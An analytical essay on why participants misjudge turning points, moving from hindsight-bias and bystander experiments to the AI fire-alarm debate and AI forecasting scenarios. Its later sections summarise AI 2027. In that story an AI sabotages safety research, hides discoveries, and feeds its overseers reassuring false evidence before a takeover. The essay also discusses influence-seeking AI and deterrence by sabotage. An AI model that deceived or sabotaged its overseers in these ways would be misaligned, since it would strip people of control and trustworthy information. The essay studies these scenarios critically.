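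Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Balzer (2019), in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*, argues that the intelligence improved during the crisis but that President Jimmy Carter's administration did not believe the Shah could fall. A survey of declassified records by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group, found that analysts and diplomats struggled to understand events but sometimes supplied considerable detail. These accounts fit the findings of Connelly and colleagues, since a mildly worded report is easier to dismiss when its readers already think the outcome impossible. The explanations differ over whether the embassy or the White House needed to change. Clearer cables would have helped if the embassy's caution was the main obstacle, but probably not if the White House had already ruled out the Shah's fall.

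### Late citations and inconsistent reviewers

Science offers larger samples because each citation leaves a dated record. A "Sleeping Beauty" is a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts many citations. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke et al., 2015) introduced a measure of this delay, the beauty coefficient.

The calculation starts with a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its peak year. For each year in between, the gap between the line and the paper's actual citations is divided by the number of actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum of the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. One that receives no citations for 40 years and then peaks at 20 in the next year scores about 400.

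Ke and colleagues found that existing models of how citations accumulate could not predict delayed recognition. The papers with the most extreme delays tended to become important in a discipline other than their own. Their original readers may therefore have been right that the papers were of little use to them. The transformer's later use on images is a milder example of work becoming important outside its original area.

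Long delays are uncommon, however. According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), highly cited papers commonly receive most of their credit within three to five years. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that the longer a paper has gone almost uncited, the less likely it is ever to attract attention. Someone who ignores an old, uncited paper is therefore usually right. But citations measure attention, so an important paper that nobody has rediscovered would not appear in these figures.

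Reviewers at machine-learning conferences have to judge a paper's importance within weeks. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS (then called NIPS), which published the transformer paper in 2017, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and the committees often disagreed. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports much the same result in both years, with about half of the accepted papers likely to change if the reviewing were done again. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so random selection would have changed about three-quarters of the list, which means the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

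In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the 2014 chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, compared the reviewers' scores with later citations. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between scores and citations about seven years later. They also traced 680 rejected papers to their eventual place of publication, and among these, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising weak papers and poor at recognising strong ones.

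Part of that contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers had all scored fairly well and a correlation is harder to detect when scores differ little. Even so, the reviewers were specialists who had read the papers carefully, and their scores did not usefully predict which accepted papers would become influential.

### An institution that waits

The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American organisation, has a committee of economists that dates the start and end of US recessions. Early economic figures are often revised, so the committee waits until it has enough data to make a later correction unlikely. It has taken between four and 21 months to announce each turning point. By its own account, it has not changed a date since it was formed in 1978.

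On 1 December 2008 the committee announced that the economy had peaked in December 2007. By then the recession was a year old, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed eleven weeks earlier. An announcement in the spring of 2008 would have been more useful to people making decisions, but the figures were more ambiguous then, and the committee might have had to withdraw it.

In 2020 the committee moved faster. On 8 June it announced that the economy had peaked in February, seeing no need to wait because the fall in employment and production was so deep and widespread. In July 2021 it dated the end of that recession to April 2020, so the recession had ended before the committee announced that it had begun. The committee can take this long because nobody has to wait for it before acting. Congress passed its main relief package on 27 March 2020, more than ten weeks before the committee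 announced the peak.

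## Experiments on hindsight and on reacting to a warning in company

By the time historians or a committee decide that an event mattered, the people who took part know how it turned out, and this knowledge changes what they remember expecting. Experiments on hindsight bias are therefore relevant to claims of having seen a turning point coming. Other experiments are relevant to participants' silence, because people who notice a warning sign may not react while others are watching.

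### What people think they would have known

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight with students in Israel. He published them in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. The students read about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. The outcome differed for each group, so three of the four received false information.

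| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four different events. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Students who had learned of a British victory rated the fact that British officers became cautious only after severe defeats at 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, compared with 4.28 among students who knew no outcome. Similarly, the training cost in DeepSeek's V3 report may look like the obvious thing to notice only because readers know what happened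 to Nvidia's shares.

Learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise an estimate. If someone draws two red and two blue balls from an urn and then another blue one, she should conclude that blue balls are somewhat more common than she had thought. In his second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked students who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it.

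In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who knew the outcome themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This result applies to critics as much as to participants, so anyone who now says that OpenAI's staff should have expected a million users is probably overestimating how likely that looked in November 2022.

### What people remember having predicted

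In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth tested people's memory of their own forecasts, which is closer to what an interviewer asks of a witness. Before President Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trips, the students were unexpectedly asked to reproduce their original numbers, and then to mark which events had happened.

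For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% two weeks after the forecast and 84% three to six months after it. The study had only 116 students, and the difference between the two shares falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If memory does drift further with time, interviews conducted two years after ChatGPT's launch should be trusted less than those conducted two months after it.

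The bias was much weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Only 57% of the students mostly remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which chance could explain. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may pay less attention to what did not happen. If the same is true in AI, people remember their expectations of ChatGPT less reliably than their expectations of a false alarm such as the Sora app.

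The students also forgot how surprised they should have been. By their later account, about 10% of the events they had given no chance did happen, but hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance did.

### How large the bias is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

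Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a successful replication. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists that study as having 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, but the published confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that figure and probably contains a misprint.

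FORRT lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Pinto and Seda's team both added a test for depressive symptoms and describe their main result in nearly the same words, so the two entries may refer to one study. Both replications with published sample sizes used the version in which people imagine not knowing an outcome, so they don't show how well the result about remembered forecasts, which matters more for testimony, would replicate.

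### Claims of foresight and claims of surprise

Hindsight bias is a reason to give less weight to Amodei's statement that Anthropic had noticed V3 in December, and to Altman's that he had expected ChatGPT to do well. Both men may still have been sincere, since Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that the bias probably comes mainly from how people process information, and less from a wish to look good.

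The experiments also suggest a limit to how much people's recollections should be discounted for hindsight. With a shift of ten points, someone who gave an event a 30% chance might remember giving it 40%, but someone who firmly dismissed it would not usually remember confidently predicting it. However, the students who read about a war in Nepal had no reputation at stake, and executives who retell a famous success may exaggerate more.

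Hindsight bias makes past events seem less surprising, so it cannot explain why people say they were surprised. Such claims need other checks, such as comparing OpenAI's later testimony with earlier interviews and posts. Private messages would also help, because someone who is modest in public may have been more confident in private.

Warning witnesses about hindsight bias is unlikely to help. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but suggests that helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce the bias. An interviewer could, for example, show OpenAI's staff their server orders and holiday plans from November 2022 before asking what they had expected.

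Historians are also vulnerable to hindsight bias, because they nearly always know the outcome. Gill and colleagues propose that historians write down what they expect records to show, and how confident they are, before anyone reads them. They also propose tournaments in which historians predict the contents of newly released documents that only the organisers have seen. They report no trial of either idea.

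Historians could use the method to study what OpenAI forecast before it released ChatGPT. A historian could state now how likely it is that the company's files contain an estimate of more than 100,000 users in the first week. A later lawsuit might then reveal whether they do, although Gill and colleagues acknowledge that some records never come to light.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room, then let smoke into it through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, even though the smoke became thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who each sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, 10% reported it.

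If three students had each reacted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), so nearly all of the eight groups would have raised the alarm. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between that prediction and the observed result is too large to be due to chance.

The students may have stayed silent because they thought that there could be a fire but did not want to look frightened in front of the others. Alternatively, each may have seen that the others were calm and concluded that the smoke was harmless. In the first explanation, the students recognise the danger but hide their reaction, whereas in the second, the presence of other people stops them from recognising it. According to Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts, Latané and Darley favoured the second explanation, and students who stayed in the room reportedly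 said that they had not thought it was smoke.

The results don't show which explanation is right, because people in company would sit still under either one. Letting students report the smoke without the others knowing would help distinguish them. If embarrassment was the cause, many more students would then report it.

This matters for measurements of recognition lags, which usually rely on public signs. An official who said nothing about V3 in December 2024 may have been worried but unwilling to say so. Embarrassment is a weaker explanation for investors, because a fund manager can sell shares without telling rivals. Embarrassment may have affected the poll on OpenAI's Slack, where colleagues ridiculed the suggestion of a million users. Anyone who secretly agreed had a reason to keep quiet, so a secret ballot might have produced some higher guesses.

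### Yudkowsky's argument that AI has no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to AI in 2017. He pointed out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. In his view, people leave when an alarm rings because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

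He argued that no event before AGI exists will do the same for AGI. Any sign that it is near will be open to dispute, so people who are waiting for permission to worry will wait until it is too late. He gave several reasons for this:

- Inventors have misjudged their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.
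- The most advanced project determines when a technology arrives, but most experts know only what an average expert knows.
- Researchers judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels. It will always feel hard, because they work on whatever the current tools can barely do.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts rested on much thought. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers led by Grace. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation could be automated, which means nearly the same thing, but they gave a 50%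 chance within 121 years.

He offered a test for telling real uncertainty from fear of embarrassment. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and feels too unsure to act. She then imagines that everyone else gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now would feel easy in that case, her hesitation came from fear of embarrassment rather than uncertainty about the date.

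His historical cases show that experts can be badly mistaken shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often they are. He chose Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, and he acknowledged that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

### Grace's reply

Grace agreed that fear of looking foolish makes people too relaxed about danger, but denied that fire alarms solve this. She described a filmed rerun of the experiment in which an alarm also rang. A person alone got up to investigate, while a person surrounded by actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to leave.

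These films show that an alarm can fail to make people leave, but not how often this happens. The actors in the first film were there to stay calm, whereas real bystanders might have left when the alarm rang, and the others might have followed. Grace also quotes people who had posted about ignoring alarms, but people who leave when an alarm rings have less reason to post about it.

She thought that alarms mostly work in more ordinary ways, which don't require everyone to change their minds at once. They wake people, make an unbearable noise, and give people a reason to leave other than their own nerves. In schools and dormitories, they also signal that an authority expects everyone to leave.

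Grace therefore expected concern about AI to grow gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. She gave the ozone layer as an example. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals damaging the layer, but smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate. She also pointed out that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what everyone should do when one rings. Writing a cautious rule long before an emergency does not make a person look frightened.

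OpenAI restricted work on Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which is a rule of this kind. This supports Grace's view that institutions can build alarms for particular dangers. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because one company was applying its own rule to one kind of danger, and outsiders did not have to agree that AGI was near.

### What the smoke experiment supports, and the warnings of 2026

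The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Grace's shared premise that people respond less to an ambiguous danger when others seem calm. Latané and Darley did not test whether a fire alarm would have fixed this. Their experiment also does not show that signs of AGI will stay ambiguous, a claim Yudkowsky inferred from the history of technology. The students were strangers with a few minutes to react, whereas people in AI have had years to argue with one another, and this difference favours Grace's account of gradual change.

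In 2026 heads and staff of AI laboratories gave public warnings. Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development, and Altman said he was deeply concerned that progress was too fast. These warnings don't refute Yudkowsky, who allowed that it might become acceptable, shortly before the end, to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years away. He predicted that even then people would disagree about the signs, and so far they do, for example about whether a takeoff has begun and what Astra's test scores mean.

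The warnings are also poor evidence that people in general have become less afraid of embarrassment. A laboratory head who says that AI is becoming extremely powerful is also advertising a product. A warning from an employee who risks a job or shares by giving it is better evidence that the speaker is sincere, but it still doesn't show what rivals, sceptical researchers and governments believe.

The warnings therefore count against the picture of a room where everyone sits silently, and support Grace's expectation that some people will speak early. They don't refute Yudkowsky's central claim. It would be refuted if competing companies, their critics and governments agreed that AGI was near, and began to act on it, before anyone had built it. His claim is hard to test before then, because he can treat any disputed warning as further evidence that there is no alarm.

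## Scenario texts and exercises: how the actors learn that the moment is decisive

A scenario is a written or played-out story of how AI might develop, which people use to think about decisions. Its characters must learn of a danger before they can decide what to do about it, so its writers have to choose whether the signs of powerful AI will stay in dispute, as Yudkowsky expected, or gradually persuade people, as Grace expected. Many scenarios have a branch point, where one decision sends the story down different paths, and the people making that decision usually know how much depends on it.

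Three influential texts rely on the actors knowing that the moment is decisive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicts that the US government will realise AGI is close and take charge of building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

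In three other texts, people either fail to recognise a decisive moment or have none to recognise. These are Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

| Text and event | Who recognises it | Signal | When | What they could mistake it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
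| Kokotajlo and colleagues: an AI deceives its makers | Company researchers, then a committee, the public and rival governments | Odd test results, a memo, a leak | Within weeks inside the company, about a month later outside | The usual quirks of AI systems |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: people lose control, in one ending | Almost nobody before the takeover | None that most people believe | More than two years late | Successful safety work |
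| Aschenbrenner: AGI comes within reach | A few hundred insiders, then Washington | Leaps in capability, frightening demonstrations, Chinese spying | Years after the insiders | Hype |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a state seeks dominance | Rival states | Spies, satellites, inspections | Before the attempt succeeds | Acceptable uses of AI |
| Christiano: people gradually lose control | Perhaps nobody in time | In one version, a chain of failures | After recovery has become impossible | Growing wealth and ordinary politics |
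| Kulveit and colleagues: people lose influence over institutions | Perhaps nobody in time | Declining human influence, if anyone measures it | No single date | Sensible gains in efficiency |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: a company builds AGI | Nobody needs to | None | Effects spread over decades | A sudden break, if the company announces one |

### The vote on Agent-4

*AI 2027* is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain speeds up its research by having its AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. By September 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

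Agent-4 has not absorbed the goals that OpenBrain tried to train into it, and it plans to build a successor that will serve its own goals. Agent-3, an older system that helps monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if they had been sabotaging it. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about takeover and deception during unrelated work. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that each anomaly alone could pass for the normal inscrutability of AI. Together the anomalies alarm the company's safety researchers, who circulate a memo that a whistleblower leaks to the New York Times in October.

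The worried researchers ask a joint committee of managers and officials to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In one ending, the committee "votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4", and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, public pressure and the members' own fears lead to a 6–4 vote to slow down and reassess.

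The committee has the same evidence in both endings, and the result changes if two of its ten members switch sides. The members are unsure whether Agent-4 is dangerous, but they all know the question is momentous. OpenAI's executives in 2022, by contrast, spent part of their meeting on ChatGPT discussing whether it was worth the company's time.

By the time of the vote, many people outside the company also know that something is wrong.

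| Group | What it knew earlier in 2027 | What it knows at the vote in October |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 OpenBrain staff | Agent-2's full capabilities, from January | The test results and the memo |
| The president and his advisers | Agent-2 in February; that AGI was probably imminent by May | The researchers' warning and the case against it |
| China's leaders | Agent-2, which they stole in February; later, Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4 | The leaked story, but they have lost their last spy |
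| American allies | Almost nothing in May; the closest allies got limited access to Agent-3 in August | The leaked story, and that the US had shown them obsolete models |
| The public | A cheaper version of Agent-3 in July, with OpenBrain's claim to have achieved AGI | The leaked story |

The allies fall behind because OpenBrain, which had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, counted only releases outside the company as deployment. The public's situation in July is closer to what it was in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, since "Everyone knows something big is happening but no one agrees on what it is."

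The public learns of Agent-4's behaviour about a month after the researchers do, a short lag by the standards of the Iranian revolution. But OpenBrain's algorithms now improve as much in a week as they once did in a year, so that month brings about four years of progress at the earlier rate.

In the slower ending, the committee has to act on suspicion to get proof. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, brings in outside experts and questions isolated copies about their earlier research. The copies contradict one another, and the company concludes that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries so that it could shape its successor. OpenBrain shuts it down only after reaching that conclusion.

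### A missed moment in the same story

The branch point depends on the company discovering the deception, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think might well not happen. They write in a footnote, "We think it very plausible that such scheming would not be caught." Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at programming and AI research, and they are unsure how much effort or expertise a real company would devote to catching it. They are also unsure whether a real system would need to lie much to carry out such a plan.

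The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, says it wrote the first ending, in which the race continues, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular result. The group says the second ending was harder to write because it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. It does not present the slowdown as a recommendation.

In the ending where the race continues, people also miss a turning point. After the vote, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which keeps alarming evidence from the committee and supplies reassuring evidence instead. People are very optimistic during the Christmas season of 2027, but the narrator says December was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. This is one of Danto's narrative sentences,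 and the characters could not have known at the time that it was true.

Earlier false alarms help explain why people miss the decisive moment. A few critics warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but others remember predictions of AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and market crashes that never came true, and dismiss the critics as cranks. In the slower ending, OpenBrain already had lie detectors for AI before the crisis, but AI companies had ignored such tools because they raised so many false alarms. False alarms were also a problem with the State Department's cables.

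### Washington's awakening

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in June 2024 that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming. He predicted a moment within a few years when "it will be clear" that AGI is close. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, he wrote, the government would be running a national effort to build AGI, which he calls The Project.

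Several signals would bring this about. AI would make further leaps in capability, and someone would give a frightening demonstration, perhaps of an AI that helped a novice make a biological weapon or hacked critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies inside American laboratories might also shock Congress. These events would persuade scientists and executives first, then the government.

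Aschenbrenner supports the prediction with two analogies. In late February 2020, he despaired that almost nobody took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The response to the atomic bomb was slower. In 1939, Albert Einstein sent the president a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. By Aschenbrenner's account, the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December, about two years after the letter.

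He expects a similar delay with AI, and writes that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He also writes that people will understand "slowly at first, then all at once", and that much depends on how a consensus forms and what warnings come first. The moment he describes is therefore closer to the end of a gradual process. The Covid analogy makes that end look more definite than it may be for AI. Full hospitals were hard to dispute, but he expects $10 trillion companies to help convince people about AI, and a sceptic could call those valuations a bubble.

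Even after the government recognizes the stakes, Aschenbrenner does not expect its decisions to be clear. He imagines officials looking at ambiguous safety measurements and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the current model. Like OpenBrain's committee, they know the period is decisive but do not know which choice is right.

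Later evidence offers some support for Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI capabilities, but not yet for the political response he expected them to produce. In the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026 and judged that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had loosened export controls. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2027–28 or later.

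Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he also argues that The Project is the only plausible response, so his forecast and his advice coincide. The AI Futures Project says it is not mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it hopes the events in its scenario will not happen.

### Recognising a rival's bid in time

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state believes that a rival's AI project poses an unacceptable risk, it sabotages the project, and the expectation of sabotage discourages states from starting such projects. The plan requires people to recognise that a rival is approaching superintelligence before it has a working system, because sabotage after that may be too late.

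The trigger is therefore a belief. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) likewise write that states would probably threaten projects they "perceived as imminent threats to their survival". Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to form such beliefs from espionage, satellite images and inspections. They also discuss how to tell a destabilising project from an acceptable use of AI.

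Critics doubt that rivals could reliably tell the difference. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists the plan's "unclear and unmonitorable red lines" among its main flaws. MIRI argues that deterrence works only if the defender can monitor the line and accurately detect when someone has crossed it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge.

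A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the image can't show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training a more dangerous one. Important advances may be even less visible. In *AI 2027*, many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on by word of mouth, and China learns about Agent-3 from a spy.

A state may start a needless conflict if it mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, but it may act too late if it waits for proof. An uncertain red line could still deter states by making them keep well away from it, but only if they thought their rivals would also hold back.

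Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe a case in which the Americans recognize that the Chinese project is a threat but cannot stop it with cyberattacks. After China steals Agent-2, the American president orders attacks on DeepCent. By then China has 40% of its AI computing power at a single site and has isolated it from outside networks, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage.

### Texts in which nobody recognises the moment

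Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes two kinds of failure. In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing what they can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, while they increasingly fail to get what they actually want, such as less crime. People grow richer for a while, and informed observers honestly disagree about whether things are going well. People may never be able to name a date on which they lost control.

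In Christiano's second story, some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Society comes to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures. People would notice the failures, but their last chance to prevent the catastrophe would already have passed, perhaps years before.

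Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole institutions. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, even if no AI plots to take power. Each replacement may look sensible to the company or agency that makes it. No single event would reveal the trend, so people would notice it only by tracking how much influence they still have.

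Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that AGI would be a decisive event. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapons, whose effects were immediate and impossible to miss. The economic effects of AI depend on how organisations adopt it and change how they work, a process Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. On their view, a company could announce AGI without any sudden change following.

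If they are right, people who fail to notice the arrival of AGI have missed little, but if Christiano is right, people can miss the point after which they cannot recover. Both accounts predict a period in which AI improves, wealth grows and nobody can name a turning point, so people living through it could not easily tell which account was true.

### Scenarios published in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its own story of the vote in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, so it would lose its lead sooner if it paused to investigate a suspicion. The second major change is to the assumption, in the slower ending of *AI 2027*, that OpenBrain learns of Agent-4's misalignment and shuts it down.

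The same team has also described what it thinks governments should do. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, the rapid cycles in which AI builds ever better AI. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on safety. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, appears to describe the same plan in Axios' *First look* (2026). He wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

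A slower pace makes late recognition less harmful. A government that takes six months to understand what is happening loses half of a one-year transition but only a twentieth of a ten-year one. But the two governments must sign the deal before the explosion it is meant to prevent, so they would have to act on a forecast. To verify compliance, they would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a violation, a difficulty that critics raise about MAIM.

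### What facilitators tell the players

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies, and facilitators judge the results of their moves. When a facilitator announces that a company has built a powerful new system, the players learn as fact what real officials would have to infer from rumours, test scores and the company's own claims. If everyone hears the announcement, it also creates the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought real signs of AGI would not provide.

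Players can learn a lot from the setting even if no one announces that the moment is decisive. They have come to play a game about advanced AI, so they expect something important to happen within a few hours. Facilitators also seldom spend most of a session on events that come to nothing, although most events in real life do. An exercise can therefore show how people negotiate or make decisions once they are alert, but it provides little evidence of how soon they would have become alert on their own.

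In some exercises, players don't have all the facts. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop game, one participant plays the AI systems and can conceal their aims, so the other players have to judge from the AIs' words and actions whether to trust them. These players face the same doubt as OpenBrain's committee, but they know from the start that deception is possible and that their decision about the AI may determine how the game ends.

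In Robot Insurgency, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior American officials responding to a destructive cyberattack. They knew from the first briefing that they faced an emergency, but did not know at first who or what was behind the attack. Their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a hostile state or AI that nobody controlled, because threats that might deter a government would not deter a runaway program.

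To measure recognition, facilitators would have to hide an event's importance as well as its cause. They could give players a long series of ordinary reports on AI, place one decisive development among them, and record when each team first treated it as important. Some sessions would have to contain no such development, so that facilitators could also count false alarms.

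## What misrecognition implies for scenarios whose actors know

Most scenario writers let their characters notice the decisive moment. Given how OpenAI's staff judged ChatGPT and how investors judged V3, that is a large assumption. The argument against it has four steps:

1. People who take part in turning points often misjudge them at the time.
2. In some scenarios, the outcome depends on characters who recognise the turning point correctly and soon enough to act.
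3. Real decision-makers would probably do no better than participants have done so far.
4. Those scenarios therefore overstate how much deliberate choice would happen at the branch point.

The third step of this argument is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it, and most objections are to that step.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates the overstatement. Suppose the committee in *AI 2027* has a 50% chance of voting to slow down once it has seen the evidence against Agent-4, but there is only a 60% chance that anyone notices the evidence in time. The chance of a deliberate slowdown is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. There is also a 30% chance that the committee knowingly decides to continue, and a 40% chance that the company continues because nobody raised the question. *AI 2027* gives no such odds for its two endings, and it acknowledges that the deception might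 go uncaught. But its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to ask how likely the vote is to happen at all.

The first step of the argument assumes that AI will have some decisive moments, since people can only miss a turning point that happens. The argument therefore does not show that there will be none. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI would be such a moment, but their reasons do not concern people's ability to recognise one.

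Experts also err by expecting too little progress, so misrecognition does not show that AI will progress slowly either. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November an outside investigation estimated that the speedup at Anthropic was about a factor of two, and Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

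People still make choices at turning points they fail to recognise. OpenAI's executives chose to release ChatGPT, but they were weighing staff time and scarce chips. A scenario in which nobody recognises the branch point would still contain meetings and decisions, but about schedules, budgets and customers.

### Whether a laboratory can measure its way out

One objection is that ChatGPT is the wrong comparison, because OpenAI's staff misjudged how many people would use it, whereas scenarios mostly depend on what an AI system can do, which a laboratory can test. Anthropic's 2026 attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up its own research is a better comparison.

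Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had written down a threshold in advance, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

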